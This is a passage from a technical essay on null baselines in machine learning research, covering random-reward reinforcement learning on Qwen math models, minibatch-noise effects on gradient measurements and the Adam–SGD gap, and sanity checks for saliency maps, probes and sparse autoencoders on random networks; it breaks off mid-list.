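Language models can learn by reinforcement from questions whose answers a program can check. A common algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model writes a group of answers to each question. Answer i earns a reward r_i, usually 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't, and its advantage is

A_i = (r_i − average reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

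If two of four answers receive a reward, those two have an advantage A of +1 and the other two have an advantage of −1. If all four receive the same reward, every advantage is zero. Training makes the tokens in answers with positive advantages more likely and the tokens in answers with negative advantages less likely. For each token, let ρ be its current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. In the basic algorithm, the token contributes A∇ρ to the gradient.

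Now suppose that a coin flip decides each reward. The advantages in a group always add up to zero, and every answer has the same chance of a reward, so the expected advantage of each answer is zero. The advantage is also independent of what the answer contains, which gives

E[A∇ρ] = E[A] · E[∇ρ] = 0.

When rewards are random, each update still moves the weights, but the expected gradient is zero. Training on random rewards is therefore a null baseline for the claim that a model learns something from a reward.

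Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, ran this baseline on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters from the Chinese company Alibaba. Before the training, it solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. All of the rewards they tried raised its score:

| What earned a reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The most common of 64 answers from the untrained model | 27.1 |
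| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Any answer inside a box, as the model's standard prompt requests | 13.8 |

Random rewards, assigned by coin flip, gave a Qwen model almost three-quarters of the gain it got from correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models mostly gained nothing from random rewards or got worse. Shao and colleagues also tested two published methods that train with little or no supervision, and again found large gains on Qwen models and often none on others. A researcher who tests a new reward only on Qwen therefore can't tell whether it is more useful than a random one without testing a random one too.

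In a control run with every reward set to zero, the score stayed the same. This rules out a fault that raises scores without any learning. But setting the rewards to zero also removes the random updates, so the control can't show how those updates raise the score.

### Clipping as a hidden signal

GRPO clips updates to keep the model from changing too fast. With the usual setting, a token stops contributing to the gradient if its advantage is positive and ρ is above 1.2, or if its advantage is negative and ρ is below 0.8. When ρ is above 1.2, only negative advantages contribute, so the average update lowers the token's probability, and when ρ is below 0.8, the average update raises it. With clipping, the expected gradient is therefore nonzero even when rewards are random.

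Clipping affects likely and unlikely tokens differently. If a token's original probability is 0.85, its probability would have to exceed 1.02 before the downward push began, which is impossible. A token with an original probability of 0.02 reaches its limit at 0.024. Shao and colleagues argue that clipping therefore favours likely tokens and strengthens the model's existing tendencies.

One such habit in Qwen2.5-Math-7B is writing Python code, even though the model can't run it. Before the training, 65% of its answers contained code. It got 60.9% of these right, compared with 28.0% of the others. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%. If the accuracy of each kind of answer had stayed the same, this shift would have added about 10 points of accuracy, or roughly half of the gain. Making the model before this training begin its answers with a sentence about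 using Python added 15 points, but the same sentence lowered the accuracy of Llama models.

To test the clipping explanation, Shao and colleagues removed clipping from the algorithm. In other runs they kept it but took only one step for each batch of answers, so ρ was still 1 and clipping had no effect. Training with any of these changes gave no reliable gain over 650 steps, which supports their explanation, but individual runs without clipping were erratic and some reached high scores. In the first version of the paper, Shao and colleagues left the exact mechanism to future work. In the abstract of the February 2026 revision, they present clipping as the explanation and add that such gains don't reflect "genuine capability improvements".

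### Memorised problems and low starting scores

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proposed a different explanation, that the test problems were in the model's original training data (contamination). They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems word for word and answered 53.6% correctly. For Llama3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a newer benchmark, neither model completed any problem exactly. This is strong evidence that Qwen had memorised many MATH-500 problems, but it doesn't show that random rewards work by helping the model recall them.

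To test that link, Wu and colleagues trained the model on randomly generated arithmetic, which it could not have memorised. Performance improved steadily with correct rewards but not reliably with random ones. They concluded that mathematical ability can't explain the gains on MATH-500. But besides ruling out memorisation, their test replaced competition problems with long calculations, and its correct reward gave partial credit for close answers.

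AIME, an annual mathematics competition, provides a more closely matched comparison. Shao and colleagues found that random rewards added 10.2 points on the 2024 problems. On the 2025 problems, which are newer than the model, every reward except the correct one changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Wu and colleagues found that the model could complete 20% of the truncated 2024 problems and none from 2025. These results fit the contamination explanation, but each set has only 30 problems, so 10 points is about three problems.

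Part of the gain may also come from an artificially low starting score. Wu and colleagues found that the official chat format, a fixed wrapper of text around the question, sharply lowered the untrained model's score, and that the apparent gains from training largely brought it back to the score it could reach without the wrapper. Shao and colleagues also found that the model was very sensitive to the wording of the prompt, and that even meaningless placeholder text could raise its score considerably. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several reinforcement learning papers with official or standardised ones, and listed *Spurious Rewards* first among the cases they examined. Scoring a frozen copy of the starting model under several prompts would show how much of a gain is possible without training.

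### A re-examination of both explanations

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, repeated the random-reward runs on Qwen2.5-Math-7B with and without clipping. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens. Runs without clipping often improved, and some runs with it got worse. If this result holds, the gains don't require clipping.

The model's answers don't have to become less varied for its accuracy to improve. Without clipping, the entropy of its answers, a measure of their variety, increased during training, sometimes while accuracy was also rising. With clipping, entropy fell, but this brought no reliable improvement on harder training problems.

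Chen and colleagues also calculated that the unclipped part of the update is typically at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This is weaker evidence than the runs. Under random rewards, the unclipped part averages to zero, so its sum over n independent answers grows only as √n, while a bias in a constant direction grows as n. A bias 17 times smaller than the unclipped part for a single answer could therefore equal it in size after about 300 answers.

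Chen and colleagues' evidence against contamination is mixed. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a smaller model that may also have memorised test problems, did not make similar gains, so contamination alone isn't enough to produce them. A Llama model trained on a stronger model's outputs did improve, so the effect isn't specific to Qwen. In one run without clipping, its score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% in 100 steps before training became unstable. But they describe the Llama family as uncontaminated in one place and elsewhere state that both this model's base and its teacher show contamination on MATH-500, so the Llama result can't rule out memorisation.

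They propose instead that stronger models benefit more from random rewards. If n of G answers are correct, ideal rewards for the correct answers would exceed the group average by a total of n(G − n)/G. Random rewards lose all of this on average, and the variance of the loss is n(G − n)/(4G). With 16 answers, the variance is 1 when 8 are correct and 0.44 when 14 are, which could explain why stronger models have steadier training curves. But the calculation doesn't explain why a model should improve, because correct answers gain nothing on average.

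The conflicting results on clipping may come partly from different set-ups. Chen and colleagues asked the model to put its final answer in a box. They state that the earlier study, by Shao and colleagues, left this instruction out, but Shao and colleagues report using the model's official prompt, which includes it. Chance could also account for much of the conflict. Both groups saw large differences between runs without clipping, and Chen and colleagues used six runs for each of the stricter clipping limits they tried. With six runs on each side, even if all six improved on one side and only two on the other, Fisher's exact test would give p = 0.06.

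Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed the dispute in *Checking the Checkers* and concluded that it was still unclear whether clipping, contamination or model strength was the explanation. Of the 46 studies in their survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family. They recommend that researchers include runs with random and format-only rewards, test a second model family, and use problems published after the model's training data was collected. To settle the question about clipping, researchers would also need many more runs with and without it, using the same prompt and matched seeds. Scoring every trained model on both old and new problems would test the contamination explanation without further training.

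## Separating minibatch noise from learning

Minibatch noise can distort a measurement made on a small batch, and it can also move the weights to places where even an exact measurement is easy to misread. Measuring on more data fixes only the distortion. To see how noise affected the weights, researchers have to change the noise during training.

### The length of a noisy gradient

If g is the full gradient and ξ is the minibatch noise, the expected squared length of a minibatch gradient is

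E|g + ξ|² = |g|² + 2g·E[ξ] + E|ξ|² = |g|² + V/B,

where B is the batch size and V is the total variance, meaning the variance of a single example's gradient added up over all the weights. The middle term disappears because the noise averages to zero, but the squared length of the noise does not. With |g|² = 1, V = 1,000 and B = 100, the expected measurement is 11, of which 10 is noise.

This bias can create false trends. If the true squared length falls from 100 to 0.01 during training and V stays the same, the measured value falls from 110 to about 10 and then levels off, as if the network had stopped improving. When the true squared length is 1, raising the batch size from 100 to 1,000 lowers the measured value from 11 to 2 without any change in the network.

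The inner product of gradients from two independent batches removes the bias. Every term that contains noise now averages to zero, so

E[(g + ξ₁)·(g + ξ₂)] = |g|².

The researcher can do this without extra data by splitting the existing batch of 100 into halves. Each half has an average squared length of 21, but their inner product still averages 1.

A single inner product can be far from the true value, or even negative. For two batches of 100, the typical error is about 0.35 if the noise spreads evenly over 1,000 directions, but more than 3 if the same noise lies in only ten. Researchers should therefore average over many pairs.

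The batches must also be close to independent. Many training programs draw examples without replacement, a case analysed in *The Effect of Mini-Batch Noise on the Implicit Bias of Adam* (Cattaneo and Shigida, 2026). For a dataset of N examples, the paper's definitions give a noise term of (V/B)(N − B)/(N − 1), which is zero when the batch is the whole dataset. The noise in two batches with no examples in common is then slightly negatively correlated, which lowers the expected inner product by V/(N − 1). In the example, the reduction is 0.02 for a dataset of 50,000 but about 5 for a dataset of 200.

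### Directions that change with the batch

Comparing two batches at the same step also gives a null baseline for claims about direction. GaLore, a method for training language models with less memory, keeps only the strongest directions of each weight matrix's gradient and recalculates them at regular intervals. Differences between successive sets look like movement during training.

Thomas (2026), in *No Subspace to Track*, measured how much of this movement remains when no training happens between measurements. In a model with 160 million weights, successive sets of 128 directions differed by 0.742 of the maximum possible distance. Sets from two halves of one batch at the same step differed by 0.725, and only about 39 of the 128 directions were reproducible between halves. Most of the apparent movement therefore came from the choice of examples.

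The baseline depends on batch size and training stage. An estimate from half a batch has twice the noise variance of one from a full batch, so a fair comparison uses the same amount of data for every estimate. The same-step distance ranged from 0.64 to 0.71 across five points in the model's training, so researchers should measure it at the same stage as the effect.

A direction that changes with the batch can still contain real signal. Averaging 64 gradients should shrink pure noise by a factor of 8, but Thomas found that the weakest directions shrank only by a factor of about 2.5 to 4, so they do contain real signal. They change with the batch because neighbouring directions are so similar in strength that a small disturbance can change which ones rank in the top 128.

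### Gradient descent in a tiny subspace

Noise can also produce a misleading pattern when the measurement uses all the data. In a network that sorts inputs into k classes, the Hessian of the loss usually has about k eigenvalues much larger than the rest. Their eigenvectors are the dominant directions, in which the loss curves most sharply. Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018), in *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, found that soon after training begins, almost all of the squared gradient norm lies along these directions, and that the space they span changes little over hundreds of steps.

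They tentatively concluded that learning happens mostly in the dominant directions. To first order, a step of size η lowers the loss by η|g|², so if nearly all of the gradient g lies in those directions, a step that keeps only that part should lower the loss almost as much.

Gur-Ari and colleagues calculated the gradient and the Hessian on the entire training set, so the bias in minibatch gradient lengths can't explain the alignment. But they trained the networks with SGD, so noise had already influenced the weights.

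A loss with two weights shows why this matters. Let

L = ½(100x² + y²),

which has curvature 100 along x and 1 along y. The gradient is (100x, y). If noise keeps both weights at the same typical distance from zero, the squared gradient is 10,000 times as large along x as along y. More than 99.9% of it lies along the steep direction, although x is only moving back and forth around its best value.

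Noise spreads the weights equally in x and y if its variance is proportional to the curvature. If the variance is instead the same in both directions, x spreads only a tenth as far as y, because SGD pulls x back towards zero more strongly. A formula in *Suspicious Alignment of SGD* (Deng, Liao and colleagues, 2026) then gives a steep share of about 100/101, or 99%. Real noise is closer to the first case. *The alignment property of SGD noise* (2022) found it strongly concentrated in steep directions.

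In the same example, the second-order term can cancel the decrease in loss that the first-order argument predicts along the steep direction. Suppose the learning rate is 0.001, y is still at 1, and x has a typical size of 0.1, which requires gradient noise with a variance of 1,900 along x. To first order, the steep part of each step lowers the loss by 0.001 × 100, or 0.1. The second-order term raises it by ½ × 100 × 0.001² × (100 + 1,900), which is also 0.1, so the steep part makes no progress on average. With a noise variance of 19 along y, the flat part lowers the loss by about 0.001 per step, which is all of the progress, although it accounts for only 1% of the squared gradient.

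### Keeping or removing the dominant part

In *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?*, Song, Ahn and Yun (2024) tested the claim by changing the updates. They trained a fully connected network on 5,000 handwritten digits, a convolutional network on 5,000 photographs and a transformer on 1,000 sentences. Once the dominant part made up more than 95% of the gradient's length, they continued training with different versions of the update, recalculating the dominant directions at every step.

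When they kept only the dominant part of each update, the loss stopped falling and later rose slowly. When they removed the dominant part, the loss fell as fast as with ordinary SGD. They made the switch when the convolutional network had only about 53% training accuracy, so the result doesn't depend on the network having almost finished learning.

To find out whether noise caused the alignment, Song and colleagues switched from minibatches to the full batch. The share of the gradient in the dominant subspace quickly dropped to near zero, and it rose again when they switched from the full batch to minibatches. Adding Gaussian noise to full-batch training also increased the alignment. The weights followed nearly the same path with and without minibatch noise, so the noise changed the gradient's direction far more than it changed what the network learned.

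The alignment is therefore a real effect, but Gur-Ari and colleagues misattributed it to learning. Later work supports this reading. *BSFA* (2025) rescales the two parts of the update separately and finds that the dominant part has little influence on training speed, while the rest has a large influence. *DOME* (Nicolas, Maouche and colleagues, 2026) filters out the directions in which gradients vary most between examples, which removes most of the gradient's length but does little harm to training.

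The dominant part may still be useful. *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025) removes it from the start of training and often finds that the loss diverges at larger learning rates. Song and colleagues removed it only after SGD had brought the weights close to the valley floor.

Song and colleagues found that full-batch training, which has no minibatch noise, also aligns the gradient with the dominant directions when the learning rate is large, because the weights oscillate at the edge of stability. A researcher who removed the noise only at a large learning rate would still see the alignment and could wrongly conclude that noise never causes it.

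### When the alignment appears

Deng and colleagues calculated when alignment rises and falls for a quadratic loss with Gaussian noise. While alignment is low, steps smaller than a critical size, which is set at each point, reduce it on average, and larger steps increase it. Once alignment is very high, it falls on average at any step size. With large enough steps, alignment therefore settles in a narrow band, which moves closer to 100% as the difference between steep and flat curvatures grows.

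When the step size is constant and training starts far from the minimum, alignment first falls and then rises. In the two-weight example, the steep share starts at 99.99% when x = y = 1. It falls to about 99% when x has settled but y has not, then returns to 99.99% as y settles too. Without noise, x keeps shrinking by a tenth at every step, and after 100 steps the steep share is below 0.001%. Deng and colleagues saw the same fall and rise in simulations with 500 weights.

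Their analysis gives the step sizes at which each kind of projected update works. Along a direction with curvature λ, distance c from the minimum and noise variance κ², the expected loss falls only if

η < 2λc²/(λ²c² + κ²).

In the example with y = 1, the limit is 0.001 along x and 0.1 along y. At any learning rate between these values, updates along x alone raise the loss and updates along y alone lower it, which matches the projection experiments.

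The theory describes real networks less closely than this match suggests. It assumes that the number of dominant directions grows in proportion to the number of weights, but the image networks above had only about ten. Deng and colleagues also point out that the explanation applies only before the loss has converged. Near the minimum, the flat part of the update is mostly noise too.

### Adam and SGD without minibatch noise

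Adam often reaches a lower loss than SGD, especially on language tasks. One hypothesis was that minibatch noise has heavier tails on these tasks and that Adam handles extreme gradients better. Kunstner, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Noise Is Not the Main Factor Behind the Gap* (2023) by raising the batch size in stages until it covered the whole training set. They used two image tasks and three language tasks, tuned the learning rate separately for each batch size, and ran three seeds.

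On the language tasks, Adam still outperformed SGD when both used the full batch, often by a larger margin. Increasing the batch size beyond a certain point barely changed SGD's progress per step, while Adam's kept improving. If Adam's main advantage were its resistance to noise, removing the noise should have helped SGD more than Adam.

Full-batch steps take so much computation that the full-batch runs had far fewer steps. On Penn Treebank, a collection of news text, the smallest batches ran for 165,900 steps and the full batch for 3,200. Kunstner and colleagues therefore also compared runs after similar numbers of steps. The counts were close on Penn Treebank (about 3,300 and 3,200) but not on a question-answering task (2,741 and 60), so the Penn Treebank result is the cleaner evidence. Two of the language models also used dropout, which adds randomness, so the team repeated the full-batch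 comparison without it and found the same pattern.

They then replaced Adam with sign descent, which uses only the sign of each weight's gradient. Sign descent could do worse than SGD with small batches, but it closed most of the gap between SGD and Adam on the full batch.

A calculation for one weight shows why noise affects the two methods differently. Suppose the true gradient is 0.1 and the noise is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1. The minibatch gradient has the right sign 54% of the time, so the average sign step is only 0.08 times the learning rate. A batch 100 times as large reduces the standard deviation to 0.1, so the sign is right 84% of the time and the average step grows to 0.68 times the learning rate. SGD's average step is 0.1 times the learning rate at both batch sizes, and the larger batch only makes its steps less variable.

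Song and colleagues found another possible source of Adam's advantage that doesn't involve noise. In full-batch runs of a small transformer, they measured the effective learning rate, which is how far the weights move relative to the gradient. In the flat directions, it was 0.01 for plain gradient descent and 2.66 for Adam with momentum. In the dominant directions, Adam's was 0.0004.

### An advantage that shifts with batch size

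In *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam-SGD Gap*, Zhang, Islamov and colleagues (2026) compared Adam and SGD on text, images, DNA and molecules. They tuned the learning rate and momentum for each batch size and kept the number of training examples fixed. In most settings SGD reached the lower training loss with small batches and Adam with large ones, but the crossover batch size varied widely.

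No single factor they tested was necessary for Adam's advantage. The advantage remained when they replaced attention with convolutions in a language model, and when they trained on DNA with an alphabet of five symbols, although earlier work had attributed it to the many rare words in text. Using a transformer was not enough to produce the advantage, since SGD beat Adam by about 12% on a vision transformer trained on a large image collection with a batch size of 256.

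They also modernised an image network, ResNet-50, by replacing batch normalisation with LayerNorm, replacing ReLU units with GELU units, and using depthwise convolutions, which each take one channel as input instead of all of them. The table gives Adam's final training loss minus SGD's, so positive numbers mean SGD did better.

| Network | Adam's loss minus SGD's |
|---|---|
| Original ResNet-50 | +0.80 |
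| LayerNorm only | +0.56 |
| GELU only | +0.58 |
| Depthwise convolution only | +0.65 |
| LayerNorm and GELU | −0.03 |
| All three | −0.72 |

If the three separate effects added up, SGD would still lead by 0.21 with all three changes, but Adam leads by 0.72. GELU shifts the difference by 0.21 when added alone and by 0.59 when added after LayerNorm. Some of this interaction may be because the network trained badly with LayerNorm alone, which raised both optimizers' losses by more than 1.5.

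The effects of different factors can also overlap. In a language model that used SGD for most layers, switching only the output layer to Adam closed 69% of the gap. Switching only the embedding layer, which turns tokens into vectors, closed 33%, and switching only the normalisation layers closed 11%. These add up to 113%, but switching all three together closed 88%.

With a fixed number of examples, changing the batch size changes the number of training steps as well as the noise. A batch size of 16 allows 64 times as many steps as a batch size of 1,024. When Zhang and colleagues trained a vision transformer for more steps at a fixed batch size, the gap shrank whichever optimizer was ahead. So fewer steps, rather than less noise, could explain part of the larger gap at large batch sizes.

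Their tuning also affected the small-batch results, because the main experiments required Adam's two running averages to change at the same speed. When the team tuned the two speeds separately for a language model, Adam roughly matched SGD at batch sizes of 1 and 16, so SGD's lead there came largely from that restriction. Cattaneo and Shigida's theory also predicts that the best combination of speeds depends on batch size, though they judge it by the sharpness of the loss around the solution rather than by training loss.

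The crossover didn't always occur. Adam did better on DNA even with a batch size of 1, and SGD did better on ResNet-50 even with a batch size of 65,536. Zhang and colleagues offer a theory that can accommodate all of these patterns, but it gives an upper bound on the sum of the gradient's absolute values for sign descent and on the gradient's ordinary length for SGD. Comparing upper bounds on two different measures doesn't establish which optimizer is ahead.

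### Why both results can hold

Kunstner and colleagues showed that Adam can beat SGD without minibatch noise. Zhang and colleagues showed that the size of the gap, and sometimes the winner, changes with batch size. These results are compatible because the gap can exist without noise and still depend on how much noise there is. Larger batches favoured Adam in both studies.

If an effect persists without a factor, that factor wasn't necessary in the setting tested, though it may still contribute when present, as with LayerNorm and the transformer outliers. How much minibatch noise contributes to the Adam–SGD gap depends on the other factors, just as the effect of noise in the two-weight network depended on finite steps.

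A stepwise sequence of experiments on this question needs a null baseline in which the gap between Adam and SGD with momentum must be zero. Making ε large provides one. Adam adds this constant, which is normally small, to √s before dividing. If ε is much larger than √s for every weight, Adam divides all updates by nearly the same number and becomes SGD with momentum at a rescaled learning rate, apart from a correction in the first steps. Any gap that remains after each optimizer is tuned separately must then come from that correction, the search over settings or chance.

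The researcher can then lower ε in stages at a small and a large batch size, using the same number of steps for both. If Adam does better at both sizes but its advantage is larger with large batches, noise is reducing the advantage, not causing it. If Adam does better only with large batches, the small-batch runs need another check, because either noise or poorly chosen averaging speeds could be hiding the advantage.

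## Interpretability findings tested on random networks

Interpretability research tries to work out what a trained network has learned. A result that is the same on a network with random weights can't depend on that learning, so the random-weight null is a natural baseline. Saliency maps, probes and sparse autoencoders have all done surprisingly well on random networks or with random parts. But the baselines also have faults, some of which change the conclusion.

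### Saliency maps

A saliency map marks the pixels of an image that matter most to a network's output. The simplest kind uses the gradient of the predicted class's score with respect to each pixel, which measures how much the score would change if that pixel changed slightly. These maps look noisy, so researchers have developed alternatives:

- Gradient times input multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value.
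- Integrated gradients averages the gradient over versions of the image that range from blank to complete, then multiplies by the input.
- Guided backpropagation sets negative gradients to zero at every ReLU unit, which gives cleaner pictures.
- GradCAM makes a coarse map from the last convolutional layer. Guided GradCAM multiplies it by the guided backpropagation map.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on the network's weights. They took Inception v3, an image network trained on ImageNet, and replaced its weights with random ones in 17 stages, working from the output towards the input. After each stage they compared the new map with the original.

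In a separate test, "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" shuffled the labels on pictures of handwritten digits and clothing, then trained small networks on them. These networks memorised more than 95% of the training labels but did no better than chance on new images. A saliency map that shows how a network connects images with their labels should look different for a network that learned the real labels.

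Gradient and GradCAM maps changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM maps barely changed as the weights became random. Shuffling the labels did change the guided backpropagation maps, but they still highlighted most of the digit, so a viewer could easily have accepted one as an explanation.

Adebayo and colleagues showed how a map can look sensible without any learning, using a network with a single convolutional layer. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nearby ReLU units are active. In a uniform part of the image, neighbouring units are all active or all inactive, so the gradient is constant. At an edge, the pattern of active units changes, and so does the gradient. The map therefore traces the outlines of objects, much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no network.

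For integrated gradients and gradient times input, the result depended on whether the maps were compared by absolute or signed values. The absolute values stayed similar to the original, but the correlation between signed values fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. For example, if 80% of an image's pixels are zero and the rest have equal brightness, multiplying the image by two unrelated random gradients gives two maps that are zero in the same places. The rank correlation between the maps is 0.98 for absolute values and zero on average for signed values.

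### Objections to the saliency test

The test assumes that a good saliency method should give different maps for a trained and a random network. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that whether this holds depends on the task. In an image of a handwritten digit, the digit is the only object, so a trained network should rely on it and a random network may respond to it too. The maps could then agree even if the method works perfectly.

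They therefore designed tasks in which the correct map should differ from a random network's. In one, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to images of digits, then trained one network to identify the digit and another to identify the shape. In another, they paired photographs from two groups of classes, and only the photograph from the first group determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object for the trained networks, and its maps for random networks looked clearly different.

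One such task is enough to refute the general claim that guided backpropagation maps don't depend on the model, although the evidence is example images rather than average similarity scores. But in the original experiments, if a random network gives nearly the same map for a photograph as the trained network does, that map is still no evidence of what the trained network learned.

The order of randomization matters too. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) point out that starting at the output leaves the lower layers intact until late in the test. If those layers don't respond to a patch of grass, no layer above them can, whether its weights are trained or random. A faithful map should leave the grass blank both before and after the upper layers are randomized, so the two maps should look partly alike. The researchers saw this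 in VGG-16 after randomizing the layers from the twelfth to the output. This argument applies only to partial randomization, so it can't explain why guided backpropagation maps barely changed when every layer was random.

Binder and colleagues also found a problem with the measure of similarity. One common measure, the structural similarity index, contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C)/(σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

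where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps in a small patch, σ_AB is their covariance, and C is a small constant. A method that draws a new map of random noise every time has an average covariance of zero, so the similarity is close to zero and the method passes almost perfectly. Gradients in ReLU networks also resemble noise, which may account for part of their good result. Running a method twice on the same unchanged network would expose fresh noise. It wouldn't expose the noise in gradients, which is identical each time for a given network and image.

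Binder and colleagues got the reverse ranking with a different test. They blurred patches of each image, starting with those the saliency map marked as most important, and measured how far the class score fell. Guided backpropagation did much better than gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients. An edge detector would be a useful baseline for this test, because blurring an object's outlines is likely to lower the score whatever the network has learned.

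Both rankings could be right. A map can mark pixels that affect a network's output and still be useless for debugging that network if the map would look the same for a network that had learned something else.

Anna Hedström and colleagues later proposed two revisions of the test. One reduces the influence of noise by averaging over slightly altered copies of the image. The other avoids similarity measures by randomizing the whole network and measuring how much more complex the map becomes. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extends both original tests to networks that locate objects in images.

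Researchers still randomize models in the original order, from the output down. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) does this to a new image model, finds that the maps change, and takes this as a sign that the model relies on the highlighted regions. Passing the test is weaker evidence than the paper suggests, because a map of pure noise would pass too.

### Probes and control tasks

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property of the input from a network's activations, while the network's weights stay fixed. A linear probe calculates a weighted sum of the activations for each class and picks the class with the largest sum. If it can predict a word's part of speech from layer 6, that layer contains the information in a form a weighted sum can extract. But the probe's weights are also trained, so the probe, rather than the network, may have learned the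 task.

In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to check whether a probe succeeds by memorising. A control task gives every word in the vocabulary a random label and uses the same label wherever the word occurs. Because the labels are random, a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its label. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

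Suppose a large probe scores 97% on parts of speech and 92% on the control task, and a linear probe scores 96% and 71%. The linear probe is slightly less accurate, but its selectivity, the gap between the two scores, is 25 points instead of 5, so its result is better evidence about the network. If the control task gave every occurrence of a word its own random label, instead of one fixed label per word, both probes would score no better than chance on new text, and the control would not measure their capacity to memorise.

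Control tasks change the labels, but to find out what a network's training contributed, researchers need to keep the labels and change the network instead. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* does this for BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and for Pythia-160m, a model with 160 million weights from a family built for research. Each experiment uses the Monte Carlo p-value to compare probes on the trained model with probes on 100 randomized copies.

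| Property that the probe predicts | Null baseline | Trained layers that beat it |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews, BERT | All weights random | None |
| Part of speech, BERT | All weights random | Middle layers only |
| Latitude and longitude of places, Pythia-160m | Random layers, trained embeddings | Final layers, by a clear margin |

Every BERT layer beat random guessing on sentiment by a wide margin. Someone who used only that baseline would have concluded that all the layers had learned to represent sentiment.

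### Why a random network carries information

A random network still gives each word its own vector, the same one every time the word occurs. Suppose these vectors have length 1 and point in random directions in 768 dimensions, as many as BERT uses, and a probe receives their average over a 20-word sentence. To check for "wonderful", the probe can take the dot product of this average with the vector for "wonderful". One occurrence contributes 1/20, or 0.05, while the other words together typically contribute about 1/√(20 × 768), or 0.008. The probe can therefore easily detect the word and use it to predict sentiment.

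Much of this information survives random layers, partly because each layer adds its output to the residual stream instead of replacing what is there. To support a claim about what a network has learned to compute, researchers should therefore measure how much better the trained network does than a random one, not how much better it does than random guessing.

But BERT may still have learned something about sentiment that this test missed. The experiment trained each probe on 900 of its 1,000 sentences. Like the earlier regression on 40 neurons, a linear probe with 768 inputs will fit a lot of noise in 900 sentences unless its weights are constrained, and that lowers the power of the test. The trained model's advantage also tended to grow in later layers, as it might if the difference were real but the test was too weak to confirm it.

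The layers that failed to beat the null do contain information about parts of speech, as the paper points out, but much of it was already available from the word vectors. A property that a probe can't read directly from individual words would better test what the layers compute.

For place names, the randomized copies of Pythia kept the trained embeddings. The probe's R², the share of variance in the places' coordinates that it explained, was about 0.45 for the embeddings alone and about 0.38 after the last random layer. R² in the final trained layers was about 25 standard deviations higher than in the random ones. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it isn't necessarily large. If the standard deviation of R² across random copies were 0.002, a difference of 25 standard deviations would be 0.05.

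This null keeps the embeddings the model learned in training, so the 0.45 is partly a product of learning. Comparing the trained model with this null shows what the trained layers add to the embeddings. To measure what training added to the whole model, the null would need random embeddings as well.

### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because a network represents more features than it has dimensions, giving each feature its own direction and using only a few at a time. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover these directions. It is a small network trained on another network's activations. Its encoder turns an activation vector x into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder uses that list to rebuild x:

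x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m.

Each z is called a latent, and d is its direction. Training reduces the error in the rebuilt vector while limiting how many latents are active.

Researchers often use a language model to judge whether latents are meaningful. They give it passages in which a latent is highly active, ask it to describe what the passages have in common, and then test whether the description predicts where the latent is active in other passages. The result is an automatic interpretability score.

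Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights and on randomized copies. Some copies had new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, and others had the weights from before training. The automated interpretability scores of the trained and randomized versions overlapped for the largest model, but the trained versions had a clearer advantage among the smallest models.

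As a control, the team also gave the trained model a new random vector for every occurrence of every token, so repeated words no longer shared a vector. The scores fell close to chance. A high score therefore seems to depend more on consistent word vectors than on what the rest of the network has learned.

For example, one latent from an untrained model was highly active on the word "trainers" in three passages, about a tennis club, medical simulators and running shoes. A latent like this can get a good score because a description that mentions the word predicts its activity well, even though the latent doesn't distinguish between the word's meanings.

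Heap and colleagues measured this difference with the entropy of each latent's activity over tokens, which is higher when the activity is spread over more tokens. In trained models the entropy rose from layer to layer, while in randomized models it tended to be lower and the latents did not become more complex with depth. High entropy alone does not distinguish a trained model, since the control with inconsistent word vectors also had high entropy, but with poor scores. Only the trained model had latents with both high entropy and good scores.

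A random network can preserve the sparse structure of its input. If x = Dz, where z has only a few active features, multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, so the same few features are active but their directions change. In experiments with small random networks, Heap and colleagues found that non-linear layers can even make the output easier to describe sparsely than the input.

The result may therefore depend on the data, as it does for saliency maps. Words are already sparse and meaningful units before any network processes them, whereas a chess concept such as a fork depends on the arrangement of several pieces. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work in which SAEs extracted much more from trained chess models than from random ones. For language models, they claim only that average scores don't show a similar difference, not that SAEs find nothing extra in the trained ones.

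### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

A random transformer shows how much the language model's training contributes to the scores. To see how much the SAE's own training contributes, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model trained and made parts of the SAE random. They used three baselines:

- A frozen decoder has random directions that never change, while the encoder learns.
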